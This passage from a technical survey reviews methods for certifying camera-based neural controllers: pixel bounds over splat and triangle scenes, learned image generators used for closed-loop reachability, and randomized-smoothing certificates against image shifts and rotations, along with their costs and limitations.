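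where cᵢ is the colour of blob i. If blob j is in front of blob i, it dims blob i by the factor 1 − aⱼ. Otherwise the factor is 1. For any single camera pose, this formula gives the same colour as sorting. For a range of poses, it has the advantage of using the difference between two depths. In the example, that difference is always exactly 1 m, so the verifier finds that A is in front and the pixel's value is 0.9.

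The example is adapted from a second paper by the same five researchers, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), which is also called *Abstract Rendering* and extends the method. The order of the blobs never changes in either version of the example. If they could swap places, the pixel's value would be 0.9 in either order, but a verifier that bounded the two indicators separately would get a range of 0.5 to 1.3, which is worse than the result from sorting. Splitting the poses by which blob is in front would restore the exact answer, but no verifier could do this for every pair in a large scene.

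Li and colleagues also tested three coloured blobs with every coordinate uncertain by 0.3. At one pixel, the upper limit on red was 0.653 with sorting and 0.575 with pairwise comparison, while the highest sampled value was 0.574.

Comparing all pairs takes a lot of computation, because a scene with 113,368 blobs has about 13 billion ordered pairs and the comparison is part of the calculation for every pixel. AbstractSplat divides the image into square tiles and handles the blobs in batches, so the user can use more memory to make it run faster. On a 48 × 48 image of that scene, 4 × 4 pixel tiles took 283 seconds and 2.2 GB of graphics memory, while 8 × 8 pixel tiles with the same batch size took 110 seconds and 14.9 GB.

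### How wide the bounds are

Li and colleagues measure the gap between each pixel's lower and upper bounds as a Euclidean distance across the three colour channels. The largest possible gap is √3, or 1.73, where the bounds allow any colour. The table gives the mean gap over all pixels, next to the mean gap between the extremes in randomly sampled images. "Pieces" is the number of parts into which they split the range of poses.

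| Scene | Blobs | Camera change, up to | Image | Pieces | Time | Mean gap, bounds | Mean gap, samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego bulldozer | 56,989 | 0.1 m on every axis | 80 × 80 | 20 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Lego bulldozer | 56,989 | 17° of yaw | 80 × 80 | 60 | 138 min | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Pine trees | 113,368 | 10 m on one axis | 72 × 72 | 200 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Garden | 524,407 | 0.05 m on one axis | 100 × 100 | 1 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
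| Tree stump | 751,333 | 0.002 m on every axis | 200 × 200 | 1 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Airport | 878,217 | 0.5 m on every axis | 160 × 160 | 1 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Airport | 878,217 | 0.06° about one axis | 160 × 160 | 1 | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The method can process scenes with more than 750,000 blobs, but the bounds for the largest scenes are loose. For the airport scene, a rotation of 0.06° gives a mean gap between the upper and lower bounds that is 20 times as wide as the gap found by sampling. In ten of the paper's thirteen tests, at least one pixel had the maximum gap of 1.73, so its bounds didn't rule out any color. Li and colleagues attribute most of the looseness to the repeated multiplications in the blending step.

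Splitting into more pieces reduces the gap, but gradually. For the pine trees, going from 100 pieces to 200 lowered the mean gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and raised the time from 48 to 82 minutes.

AbstractSplat can also keep the camera fixed and let the blobs vary. Li and colleagues shifted the blobs of two trees by up to 1 m, and the bounds covered both the movement and the changes in what the trees hid. This allows certification against a moved object without reducing it to a flat cut-out. However, any shadow the object casts on the ground would stay in place, because it is part of the colour of the ground's blobs.

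### Interval images of triangle meshes

*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier method for bounding the pixels in images of scenes made of triangles. It computes an interval image, which stores a range for each colour of each pixel. The algorithm finds all the ways each triangle can appear from a region of camera positions, and records the ranges of the triangle's colours and depths at each pixel. It then discards any triangle whose nearest possible depth lies beyond the farthest possible depth of another triangle at that pixel, and merges the colours of the rest.

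For example, a red triangle about 10 m away might cover a given pixel from every camera position in the region. A green triangle 20 m away can't affect that pixel, so the pixel is certainly red. At the edge of the red triangle, another pixel is red from some positions and not from others, so its range must include red, green and the white background.

The triangle method covers camera translations but not rotations. Li and colleagues compared it with AbstractSplat on two scenes at 49 × 49 pixels, after training splat versions on images of the triangle scenes. They report that AbstractSplat was 2 to 14 times faster, though the individual times in their results give ratios from about 1.3 to 17. AbstractSplat had a smaller worst-pixel gap in seven of the eight comparisons, but its mean gap was never smaller. When the range of positions in one pine-tree test doubled, AbstractSplat's mean gap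 grew from 0.07 to 0.24, while the triangle method's stayed at 0.05. AbstractSplat is faster and can handle rotations and scenes built from photographs, but its bounds are not consistently tighter.

The triangle method, however, already includes a closed loop. Habeeb and colleagues built CamVerif, a tool for vehicles whose network takes an image and outputs left, straight or right. Each output sets a fixed velocity for a short period, such as 33 milliseconds, and the camera always points the same way. CamVerif starts with a small region of positions, computes its interval image, and uses a verifier based on CROWN to find which directions the network could output. It then shifts the region in each of those directions and repeats, building a tree of possible paths.

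All positions in a region move by the same amount, so the region never grows and the wrapping effect doesn't arise. Uncertainty about the action adds branches to the tree instead. If a branch hits an object, CamVerif traces the collision back and splits the region to check whether any real path leads to the collision.

*Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, an older paper by Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, divides space into regions within which the camera records exactly the same image from every position. In a scene of buildings, finding 22 such regions took more than nine hours. CamVerif computed one interval image for the whole starting region in three minutes and proved a 6.5 m route safe in 48 minutes.

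Larger scenes took much longer. Checking a 10.5 m route through a London street scene with 68,400 triangle edges took 82 hours, and five tests with 25.5 m routes produced no verdict in 20 hours. The tests cover a quadcopter and a warehouse robot. The robot's network was trained on hand-labelled images, not by reinforcement learning.

### Passing splat images through a network

Ji and colleagues took the next step for splat scenes by passing the pixel bounds through neural networks with CROWN. Their tool, AbstractRender, also handles neural radiance fields (NeRFs), which represent a scene as a network that returns the colour and density at any point. To render a pixel, a NeRF program blends points along a line of sight, so their order is fixed. AbstractRender can then blend from back to front, using each opacity only once:

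colour so far ← a · c + (1 − a) · colour so far

In an example with five points, this narrowed the pixel's range from 0.780–1.029 to 0.826–0.926. Sampling found values from 0.831 to 0.922. The same shortcut works for splats only if they keep their depth order, which camera rotation can change.

The paper's abstract gives an over-approximation error of up to 3%, but the bounds are much wider in most of the splat results. For the Lego bulldozer, the mean gap was 0.51, compared with 0.22 in the samples.

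In the main experiment, a camera circles an object at a fixed distance and height while a ResNet classifier labels the image. Ji and colleagues divided the circle around a splat model of an airplane into 62,832 pieces of about 0.006° each. They certified the correct label on 74.5% of the pieces, while sampling found no errors on 96.0%. For a truck, the figures were 31.9% and 71.8%. The airplane computation took 19 hours.

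The same method could give a policy with discrete actions a one-step certificate for a moved camera, but the number of pieces is a serious obstacle. The circle has only one parameter. Adding a second parameter and dividing it just as finely would require 3.9 billion pieces, which would take more than a century on the same hardware at about a second each.

Ji and colleagues bound each pixel independently, which is one source of looseness that looks avoidable. AbstractSplat computes linear functions of the camera pose as an intermediate step, and the version of CROWN that Estornell and colleagues wrote for CartPole can start from such functions. Using the two together would let the verifier exclude combinations of pixel values that no camera pose could produce.

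A closed-loop certificate also needs the dynamics and a new set of images at every step. Computing one set for the airport took 20 minutes without any splitting. At ten images per second, computing the sets for a 20-second flight would take 67 hours if the range of poses stayed equally narrow throughout, but with the present bounds it would probably widen quickly.

The two-part proof from the runway work is an alternative. Ji and colleagues tried its first part, which certifies a pose estimator. They used GateNet, a network developed for drone racing, and required its error to stay within 20%. For the splat airplane, they certified 23.3% of the camera positions along a 6 m range. Sampling found errors above the limit in nearly half of the pieces, so both the network and the bounds need improvement.

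Ji and colleagues describe their system as open-loop and leave visual control to future work. No published method appears to have propagated bounds on splat images through a policy and its dynamics. *PolyMerge* (2026) offers provably safe navigation in splat scenes by covering the blobs with solid shapes and checking for collisions with those shapes, so its proof doesn't address how a network responds to an image.

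### The reconstructed scene and the real one

AbstractSplat's proof applies to the reconstructed scene, which may differ from the real place. Ji and colleagues list this among their limitations and publish the reconstruction quality of each scene. Their airport scene, which reconstructs a simulated environment, has a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 18.8 decibels. This corresponds to a typical error of 0.11 in each colour on a scale from 0 to 1, or a distance of about 0.2 across the three colours. Rolling the camera by up to 1.5° produced a mean sampled gap of 0.21, so the reconstruction error is about as large as the effect under study. The pine-tree scene was much more accurate, with a typical error of 0.03.

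Ji and colleagues also simplify the blobs by giving each one a fixed colour. In a standard splat scene, a blob's colour can depend on the viewing direction, which helps to reproduce reflections (*AGILE-GS*, 2026). Ji and colleagues' bounds therefore leave out changes in reflections as the camera moves, such as a highlight sliding across wet asphalt. A certificate for a policy trained in a standard splat simulator would have to include this effect even if the policy were only run in that simulator.

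Habeeb and colleagues defend the use of synthetic scenes by citing track tests in which most simulated behaviours, safe or unsafe, had the same outcome in reality. These results support testing in simulation, but they aren't enough to certify a policy.

One possible remedy is to widen the pixel bounds by a limit on the reconstruction error. *QuantileGS* (2026) uses conformal calibration to compute such limits for the colours of splat images. The resulting certificate would be probabilistic, and the probability would have to apply to the whole image. If each pixel had a 99% chance of staying within its limit, a 100 × 100 image would have 100 pixels outside their limits on average.

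Another remedy is to give the policy rendered images instead of camera images. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) does this for robot policies trained by imitation. It builds a splat copy of the workspace in about 20 minutes, then updates the positions of tracked objects ten times a second using a depth camera on the robot's wrist. Its argument that small rendering errors cannot suddenly change its safety score relies on a measured, not proven, limit on how sharply the score can change. Pixel bounds for the splat scene would then apply to the images the policy receives. However, the certificate would depend on the tracking, because if the copy shows a cup 3 cm from its real position, the robot may reach for the wrong place even though the image is within the bounds.

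## A learned image generator in place of the camera

A surrogate camera can learn from examples instead of computing images from the scene's geometry as a pinhole formula or a splat scene does. Engineers collect many pairs of a state and the image recorded in that state, then train a neural network, the generator, to produce the image from the state. Because the generator's output is the policy's input, engineers can join the two into one network that takes the few numbers of the state and returns an action. Santa Cruz and Shoukry joined their runway camera to a controller in the same way, but they calculated the camera network's weights by hand from the camera's geometry.

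With the joined network, the verifier starts from a range of positions and angles instead of having to specify a set of images. It would do the same for a policy that receives the state directly, so it can use existing tools for such policies.

### A taxiing aircraft

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) verified a taxiing controller similar to Lin and colleagues' in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. Neither controller involves reinforcement learning. A network uses wing-camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, and the controller sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The images come from a flight simulator, and the controller receives them at only 8 × 16 grey pixels.

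The generator is trained as part of a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks are trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Because the GAN is conditional, both networks also receive the state. The generator also takes latent variables, which have random values during training. Katz and colleagues use two of them because p and θ do not fully determine the image. For the same p and θ, the aircraft may be beside a painted dash of the centreline or between two dashes.

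The joined network therefore has four inputs instead of 128 pixels. Katz and colleagues first trained a convolutional generator on 10,000 images from a 200 m stretch of runway. Most verification tools of the time required a simpler kind of network, so the team then trained a fully connected network to copy the generator. Training the simpler network directly as a GAN had gone badly because the network seemed to produce only views from between the centerline dashes.

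The proof divides the range of distances and headings into a 128 × 128 grid. For each cell, the verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angles the joined network can output for any state in the cell and any latent values within ±0.8. The equations of motion turn this range of steering angles into a box of next states, and every cell the box touches counts as reachable.

If the aircraft starts within 10 m of the centreline and within 10° of the correct heading, the set of reachable cells shrinks for 16 seconds to a small region near the middle of the runway, then stops changing. No later step leads out of that region, so this closed-loop certificate has no time limit. The set shrinks because the controller steers the aircraft towards the same place from every start, and this outweighs the approximation error of each step.

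### Composition and unrolling

The method loses precision in two places. Within each step, it bounds the steering angle separately from the state, ignoring that an aircraft further to the right also steers further left. Between steps, it rounds the box of next states up to whole cells and starts the next step from all of those cells. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduces both errors.

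Composition addresses the first by attaching the equations of motion to the joined network, so that the verifier bounds the next state directly. Cai and colleagues first tried this with α,β-CROWN, a successor of CROWN. The equations contain the tangent of the steering angle, and the first rough range for that angle was so wide that the tangent became infinite. They then switched to a tool that uses star sets. A star set consists of a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, with linear limits on the weights. Unlike a box, it can be slanted, so it can represent one variable rising as another falls.

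Unrolling joins two or three copies of the whole loop end to end and rounds up to cells only after the last copy, rather than after each one.

| Reachable cells | Katz and colleagues' method | Composition, one step | Composition, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one cell, after two steps | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| In the final region near the centreline | 661 | 383 | 240 |

The improvement took a lot of computation. Analyzing all the cells took 51 machine-hours with one step and 3,955 with two.

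Cai and colleagues then studied a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle. One network estimates the distance to the vehicle from a 32 × 32 image. A second network computes the braking force from this estimate and the car's measured speed. Akinwande and colleagues report that the second network was trained with DDPG, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions. The grid has 10,000 cells, each covering 0.6 m of distance and 0.3 m/s of speed.

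When it analyzed one control step at a time, the verifier could not prove any cell safe, even with the car almost 60 m away and barely moving. At 0.3 m/s, the car advances 1.5 cm in one control period of 0.05 seconds. The verifier rounds this up to the next cell, 60 cm closer, and after about a hundred steps its reachable set includes a collision. The verifier proved 384 cells safe when it unrolled two steps together, and 2,669 when it unrolled three. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided.

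Running the controller at 5 decisions per second instead of 20 made it easier to verify. Collisions occurred from 4.4% more cells, but only 3.5% of the grid remained undecided. Most of the undecided cells at the higher rate therefore came from the rounding and are weak evidence about the policy.

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues classified every cell in the grid, finding 6,536 safe and 3,464 unsafe. Working backward from the collision states resolved 3,774 of the safe cells. Bounding several unrolled steps in one calculation resolved only three, and the researchers don't yet know why it contributed so little. The proof took 1,043 GPU-hours, nearly all on cells that Cai and colleagues had left unresolved.

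### Why latent inputs widen the image set

Suppose the brightness of one pixel in a generated picture of a pendulum is 0.2 + 3s + 0.25z, where s is the angle in radians and z is a latent variable. If s covers a range of 0.01 and z runs from −0.8 to 0.8, the angle adds 0.03 to the width of the pixel's range and the latent variable adds 0.40. Halving the range of angles reduces the total width only from 0.43 to 0.415. The verifier cannot get the width below 0.40 by splitting the state space more finely unless it also splits the latent range.

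The verifier also allows z to change at every step. If z controls the lighting, the proof has to cover scenes in which the lighting changes 20 times a second.

The range of z is also hard to choose because z has no physical meaning. Katz and colleagues trained with values up to ±1 but cut the range to ±0.8 because images near the limits contained artefacts. Cai and colleagues restricted the four latent variables of their braking GAN to ±0.01. They describe each variable as drawn from a standard normal distribution, so a random draw would put all four in that range about four times in a billion. The proof therefore covers very little of the variation the GAN was built to produce.

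### A generator without latent inputs

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Model for Closed-loop Verification of End-to-End Vision-based Controller*, remove the latent variables. Their generator, the Deterministic World Model, takes only the state variables visible in the image, such as the cart's position and the pole's angle, and returns a single 96 × 96-pixel greyscale image. The paper's latest version is titled *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*.

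Instead of a discriminator, the training uses a loss with two terms. If y is the camera image, ŷ the generated image, N the number of pixels and π the policy, the generator learns to minimize

(1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ (π(ŷ) − π(y))²

The first term is a saliency-weighted reconstruction error, where the weight wᵢ is larger at pixels that matter for control. In an earlier version of the paper, these were the darker pixels, since the pole, car or track was darker than the background. The second term, the control-consistency loss, penalizes differences between the policy's actions on the generated and camera images. The constant λ balances the two terms.

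The second term is useful because a small image error can change the policy's action. If a pole is 40 pixels tall and two pixels wide, and the generator draws it one pixel too far to the right, 80 of the 9,216 pixels are wrong. The unweighted mean squared error is below 0.01 even at full contrast, but the policy may push the cart noticeably harder.

The second term also makes the generator specific to one policy. If engineers retrained the policy, they would have to retrain the generator or at least test it again. Akinwande and colleagues fit their generator to the images alone, so it does not depend on any particular policy.

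Geng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four policies, one each for CartPole, MountainCar, Pendulum and a simulated braking car. Each policy is a small convolutional network that maps a single image to a continuous action, with no separate estimate of the state. The study is therefore closer to image-based reinforcement learning than the taxiing work is.

The study measures safety by robustness, the margin by which a run meets its requirement. The braking car must never hit the vehicle ahead and must stop within 3.5 m of it. A run's robustness is the smaller of its narrowest gap and 3.5 m minus its final gap. For a box of starting states, the verifier computes an interval that contains the robustness of every run starting in the box. An interval entirely above zero, such as 0.4 to 1.8 m, proves the requirement for the whole box. An interval entirely below zero proves a violation,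 and one that contains zero, such as −0.5 to 2.7 m, leaves the box undecided.

The table compares the Deterministic World Model with a conditional GAN. Each range covers the four tasks, and the last two rows use the same starting boxes and verifier for both generators.

| Measure | Improvement over the GAN |
|---|---|
| Squared error of the images | 3.2 to 16.6 times lower |
| Error in the policy's action | 1.6 to 16.9 times lower |
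| Distance from the trajectories with the real camera | 1.2 to 50 times lower |
| Robustness interval | 1.9 to 69 times narrower |
| Reachable sets over the run | 2.0 to 637 times smaller |

These Gym tasks suit a generator without latent variables because, against a plain background, the state determines the image. On the runway, the same state can match several images, some with a dash beside the centreline and some without. A network that gives one answer for each state and is trained on squared error minimises that error by producing the average of the possible images. It would therefore draw a permanent half-bright stripe beside the centreline, which no camera ever records. The bounds on the stripe would be tight, but they would not contain either of the real images.

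Akinwande and colleagues restore a few latent variables and give them physical meanings, such as lighting and weather. In their generator, the state determines the layout of the picture, and the latent variables only rescale and shift the values in the feature maps (the grids of numbers inside the network) and in the finished image. A range of latent values then corresponds to a range of conditions that an engineer can name. They used the generator on a colour version of the braking task, where verification with the GAN needed more memory than their graphics card had. After 550 GPU-hours, they had proved 4,677 cells safe and found 3,498 unsafe. All but three of the remaining cells were still unanalyzed.

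That result is for a convolutional perception network, which replaced the original attention-based one. In ten GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and 10 with the attention-based network. But the attention-based network estimated distance more than twice as accurately.

### What a tighter verifier costs

Geng and colleagues' generator and CartPole policy together contain about 40,000 neurons, and the verifier has to bound all of them at every step. The team compared four ways of doing this.

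| Method | How it bounds each neuron | Time for one CartPole box |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | one pass forward with constant limits | about 0.07 s |
| Forward and backward relaxation | one pass forward with lines, then one backward from the action | about 0.8 s |
| CROWN | a backward calculation for each hidden neuron | about 53 s |
| Star sets | linear programs over a set with slanted sides | about 894 s |

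Intervals give the loosest bounds of the four methods. The combined relaxation gave bounds 1.8 to 53 times tighter than intervals, depending on the task, and ran 53 to 70 times faster than CROWN. CROWN's extra computation should give narrower ranges for the hidden neurons, which bring the two lines around each ReLU closer together. Star sets can keep three linear limits on a ReLU where CROWN keeps two, so they lose even less precision at each neuron. Neither advantage helps much if there is time to process only a few boxes. The combined relaxation can process about 1,100 smaller boxes in the fifteen minutes that star sets need for one.

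Smaller boxes are particularly valuable when the policy receives images. To separate the looseness caused by the generator and policy from that caused by the dynamics, Geng and colleagues computed a second reachable set from the policy's true range of actions, estimated on a dense grid. With boxes 1% as wide as the full starting set in each dimension, the generator and policy caused 36% to 62% of the excess width, depending on the task. With boxes 10% as wide, they caused 83% to 96%.

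### Splitting in four dimensions

A grid is practical for two state variables, but CartPole has four. Dividing each variable's range into 64 parts, which gives the smallest cells that Geng and colleagues allow in their four-dimensional tests, produces 64⁴ cells, or about 16.8 million. At 0.8 seconds per cell, the combined relaxation would take 155 days, while CROWN would take 28 years and star sets about 475. The combined relaxation processed about 18 boxes per second when run on the whole starting set, probably because it handled many at once. Even at that rate, the grid would take eleven days for 20 time steps of one policy. Cai and colleagues also warned that their verification time could grow exponentially beyond two dimensions.

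Most of those cells are unnecessary. The verifier can start with large boxes, keep any that it can decide, and split only the rest. Halving an undecided box in all four dimensions creates 16 new ones, and some of those splits may not help the verifier decide. Halving it in one dimension creates only two, but the verifier has to choose a dimension where the split helps.

Cart velocity shows why it is difficult to choose which variable to split. It hardly affects whether the pole stays up and has no effect on the current image, so a rule that selects the variable with the most influence on safety or on the current action will rarely split it. But a range of velocities becomes a range of cart positions at the next step. The images then differ, which loosens the bounds on the action and enlarges every later box.

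Action-guided splitting accounts for this delayed effect. It simulates runs from the box and scores each variable by how far the policy's actions diverge over the run when that variable changes. It then splits the box along the variable with the highest score. The verifier also uses a statistical model fitted to simulated runs to help order the boxes it works through.

The table shows how much of the four-dimensional CartPole set remained undecided after 800 seconds. Every row uses the combined relaxation.

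| Where the verifier cuts | Share undecided |
|---|---|
| uniform grid | 27.46% |
| all four dimensions of a box | 21.88% |
| the widest dimension | 17.94% |
| the dimension with most influence on robustness | 63.36% |
| the dimension with most influence on the current action | 86.11% |
| the dimension with most influence on actions over the run | 8.18% |

Cart velocity accounted for 34% of the cuts under action-guided splitting and 6% under the rule based on robustness. The two more complex rules that ignored the delayed effect did far worse than cutting the widest dimension, while action-guided splitting halved the undecided share relative to that simple rule. Tighter bounds are still essential, since with intervals the verifier checked more than 130,000 boxes and decided none of the CartPole set.

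On the two-dimensional tasks, the choice of splitting rule matters less. Action-guided splitting left 4.31% of the Pendulum set undecided, compared with 4.29% for the robustness-based rule. On MountainCar, a uniform grid did about as well as the other methods.

The braking task is harder. Its four-dimensional version adds the strength of the brakes and the car's deceleration without braking, to represent worn brakes and different road surfaces. Neither appears in the image, and both stay constant during a run. Action-guided splitting made 53% of its cuts on these two variables and did better than every other rule, but it left 55.55% of the set undecided.

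### The generator and the real camera

These proofs all apply to a system in which the generator replaces the camera. If the real camera produces an image outside the generator's range, the policy may take an action that the proof doesn't cover. Katz, Cai, Geng and Akinwande and their colleagues all acknowledge this. They offer several kinds of evidence that the generator is close enough to the camera, but each kind covers only some of the differences between the two.

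Katz and colleagues measure how well the generator covers its training images. For each one, they use a verification tool to find the most similar image the generator can produce in the same state, over all latent values. This is a good way to compare generators, and it exposed the one that had lost the dashes. But a close match doesn't guarantee that the policy will choose the same action. In their chosen generator's worst match, the runway's edge line lay at a slightly different angle, and the policy uses such angles to estimate its heading.

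Certifying the policy on a small ball of pixel noise around every generated image could close this part of the gap. The proof would then apply to the camera if every camera image lay inside one of these balls. Katz and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of perturbation in future work. But as with the moved pole, a ball large enough to include an image with a slightly moved line may be too large to certify.

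Measuring errors on images kept out of training is a more direct check, and the braking GAN does poorly on it. Akinwande and colleagues measured structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images. The grey braking GAN scored 0.449, and its pictures had roughly the right overall brightness but had lost the structure of the scene. Their complete proof for all 10,000 cells uses this GAN, so although it is an impressive demonstration of the verifier, it provides little evidence about a car with a camera. Their own generator scored 0.713 on the same task and 0.823 on the colour version, but they too state that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera.

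An image generator with a low average error can also have a large error in the worst state, and tests on single images don't detect errors that build up over a run.

An earlier version of Geng and colleagues' paper addressed this with conformal calibration. They ran each policy from random starting states, once with the camera and once with the generator, and recorded the largest distance between the two trajectories at any time step. From these distances, they computed a bound that has at least a 95% chance of holding for a new random start. Widening the final reachable set by the bound turns the proof about the generator into a probabilistic statement about the system with the camera.

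For CartPole, the bound was 0.093, with distance measured as the sum of the differences in all the state variables. The pole has to finish within 12° of upright, or 0.209 radians. The verifier widens the range of pole angles by the bound, so it can certify a box only if the pole finishes within about 6.7° of upright in the generated world. This reduced the share of successful cells the verifier could certify from 85% to 13%. The share fell from 93% to 65% for Pendulum, but only from 96% to 94% for MountainCar, because small errors grow less there. With the GAN, the CartPole bound was 1.472, which would widen the range of pole angles by 84° on each side and rule out every certificate. Adding the control-consistency loss had lowered the Deterministic World Model's CartPole bound from 0.111 to 0.093, so better training increases the number of states that can be certified.

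This correction accounts for the build-up of errors because it compares whole trajectories. However, its probability applies to a random start, not to each start, so failures could concentrate in one part of the set. It also requires new starts to come from the same distribution as the tested ones, with the same camera and scenery. In the Gym tasks, the "real" camera was a rendering program. The latest version of the paper drops the correction and leaves the transfer to real systems for future work.

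The taxiing certificate covers a moved aircraft, because position and heading are inputs to the generator, but it does not cover a camera that has slipped on its mount. If the wing camera tilts by 2°, every image comes from a view that the generator was not trained on. To include the tilt, engineers would have to record training images at many tilts and give the generator the angle as another input. The tilt would be an extra state variable that stays constant during the run, like brake strength in the four-dimensional braking task, except that it would affect every image from the first step. Dividing it as finely as the other two variables would increase the taxiing grid from 16,384 cells to about 2.1 million.

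## Certificates from randomly transformed images

Most of the methods described so far bound the output of the policy's network over a whole set of images, which is slow and imprecise for deep networks. Randomized smoothing instead treats the network as a black box, running it on many randomly altered copies of an image and taking the most common decision. The size of the majority determines how much the image can change before the decision might change.

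Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved such a limit for random noise on the pixels. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) adds the noise to the transformation parameters instead, so the copies are randomly shifted or rotated versions of the image.

### A vote over shifted images

Suppose a policy chooses between left and right. Before each decision, a program makes many copies of the image, shifts each by a random offset, and takes the action that the policy chooses most often. The horizontal and vertical offsets each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that the policy chooses the winning action on a random copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Fischer and colleagues' theorem guarantees the same winner for every shift γ of the original image whose length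 satisfies

‖γ‖ ≤ (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 because a standard normal variable has a 90% chance of falling below 1.28. If σ is 10 pixels and the winner has a probability of at least 0.9, the other action has at most 0.1, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. The certified radius is half of σ times the difference between these two values, which is 5 × 2.56, or about 12.8 pixels. The certificate covers a shift of 9 pixels right and 9 down, which has length 12.7, but not a shift of 10 right and 10 down.

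The proof is based on the worst case, the policy whose choice is easiest to change. With horizontal shifts only, if the image has already moved by γ and the program adds a random offset β, the policy receives the original image shifted by γ + β, so the camera's slip only moves the centre of the bell curve from which the total offset is drawn. The policy chooses A on some set of total offsets, and that set contains 90% of the original curve. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, from statistical testing, implies that the least stable such set for a slip to the right is everything to the left of 12.8 pixels. This set contains 78% of the curve after a slip of 5 pixels and exactly half after a slip of 12.8 pixels. Any other set that contains 90% of the original curve contains at least as much after the same slip.

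Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program uses the vote counts to calculate a lower confidence limit for it. The number of votes therefore caps the radius, even when all the votes agree. The table shows this cap for a two-way vote with σ = 10 pixels and a 0.1% chance that the limit is wrong.

| Unanimous votes | Lower limit on p_A | Certified shift in pixels |
|---|---|---|
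| 10 | 0.501 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 15.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 24.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 38.1 |

This cap explains a result in *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021), which certified image classifiers against shifts of up to 100 pixels on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, cropped to 224 × 224 pixels. With a standard deviation (σ) of 20 pixels, *TSS* certified no images, because the 100,000 votes it used can certify shifts of at most about 76 pixels at that σ, however good the network is. It certified 50.0% of images with σ = 30 and 55.4% with σ = 40.

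### When two transformations make one

The proof depends on the step in which a slip of γ followed by an offset of β equals a single shift of γ + β. Written for a transformation φ of an image x, the condition is

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, α + β)

Fischer and colleagues call such transformations composable. Li and colleagues use a wider class, which they call resolvable, where the combined parameter can be a smooth function of α and β other than their sum. This class includes simultaneous changes of brightness and contrast.

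Even whole-pixel shifts can break the condition at the edge of the image. If a program shifts a row of pixels one place to the right, the last pixel drops out, and shifting the row back cannot restore it. Li and colleagues note that filling the gap with black breaks the condition, so they fill it by reflection, which they describe as additive. Strictly, reflection also breaks the condition, because it doesn't recover the lost pixel. The condition holds exactly only if the pixels that leave on one side return on the other. A real camera records new scenery at the edge, not mirrored or returning pixels.

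Fractional shifts break the condition because each interpolation blurs the image. Shifting the row of pixels 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 right by half a pixel gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and shifting it by another half pixel gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. A single shift by one pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The two results should be the same, but they are 0.61 apart in Euclidean distance.

Rotating an image requires interpolation at almost every angle, so turning it by 15° twice gives a different result from turning it by 30° once, and turning it back by 15° does not restore the original. If the camera has rolled by 15°, the vote is over images blurred twice, while the certificate came from a vote over images blurred once. A policy that reacts to the extra blur could change its decision inside the certified radius.

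### Two ways to repair rotation

TSS avoids the problem by voting over pixel noise instead of angles. It rotates the image to closely spaced angles in the range and, at each angle, takes a vote over copies with random pixel noise. The original theorem for pixel noise then certifies a Euclidean ball around each rotated image. As the angle changes, the image traces a curve, and the remaining task is to show that the balls cover the curve.

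Li and colleagues bound the distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest sampled one. Between each pair of neighbouring angles, they rotate the image to a much finer set of angles and measure the distances. They then add a margin for how much the distance could change between those finer angles, using a limit on the distance's slope, as DeepG does for its lines. If the bound is smaller than every ball's radius, the certificate holds for all angles in the range.

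The two levels save much work because only the coarse angles need votes. A typical run on CIFAR-10 used 556 coarse angles, with 200 fine angles for each interval between them. This required about 111,000 rotations of a small image, which took less than two seconds, but only 556 votes. Each vote uses up to 10,000 noisy copies, although the program stops early once it is clear whether the ball is large enough.

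Fischer and colleagues keep the vote over random angles but make the prediction at each angle tolerant of blur. Suppose rotating an image twice always gives a result within a distance E of rotating it once by the combined angle. If the network's prediction is the same everywhere within E of each rotated image, the extra blur cannot change any vote, and the formula for composable transformations applies again. To get this tolerance, they decide the prediction at each angle by a second vote, taken over copies of the rotated image with random pixel noise. Because the votes are nested, a single MNIST image with 200 random angles and 10,000 noisy copies per angle requires two million network evaluations.

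Finding an E that holds for every random angle is too expensive, so they allow a small probability ρ that the blur exceeds E. The radius then becomes

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A − ρ) − Φ⁻¹(p_B + ρ))

which treats every such failure as a vote for the other side.

TSS and DeepG start from the untransformed image and prove that its rotated versions get the same decision. The choice of starting image matters more for a policy than for a benchmark, because a robot whose camera has slipped has only the rotated image. It makes no difference for pixel noise, since a ball around the altered image also contains the original, but a certificate around an image rotated with interpolation does not cover the original, because no further rotation recovers it.

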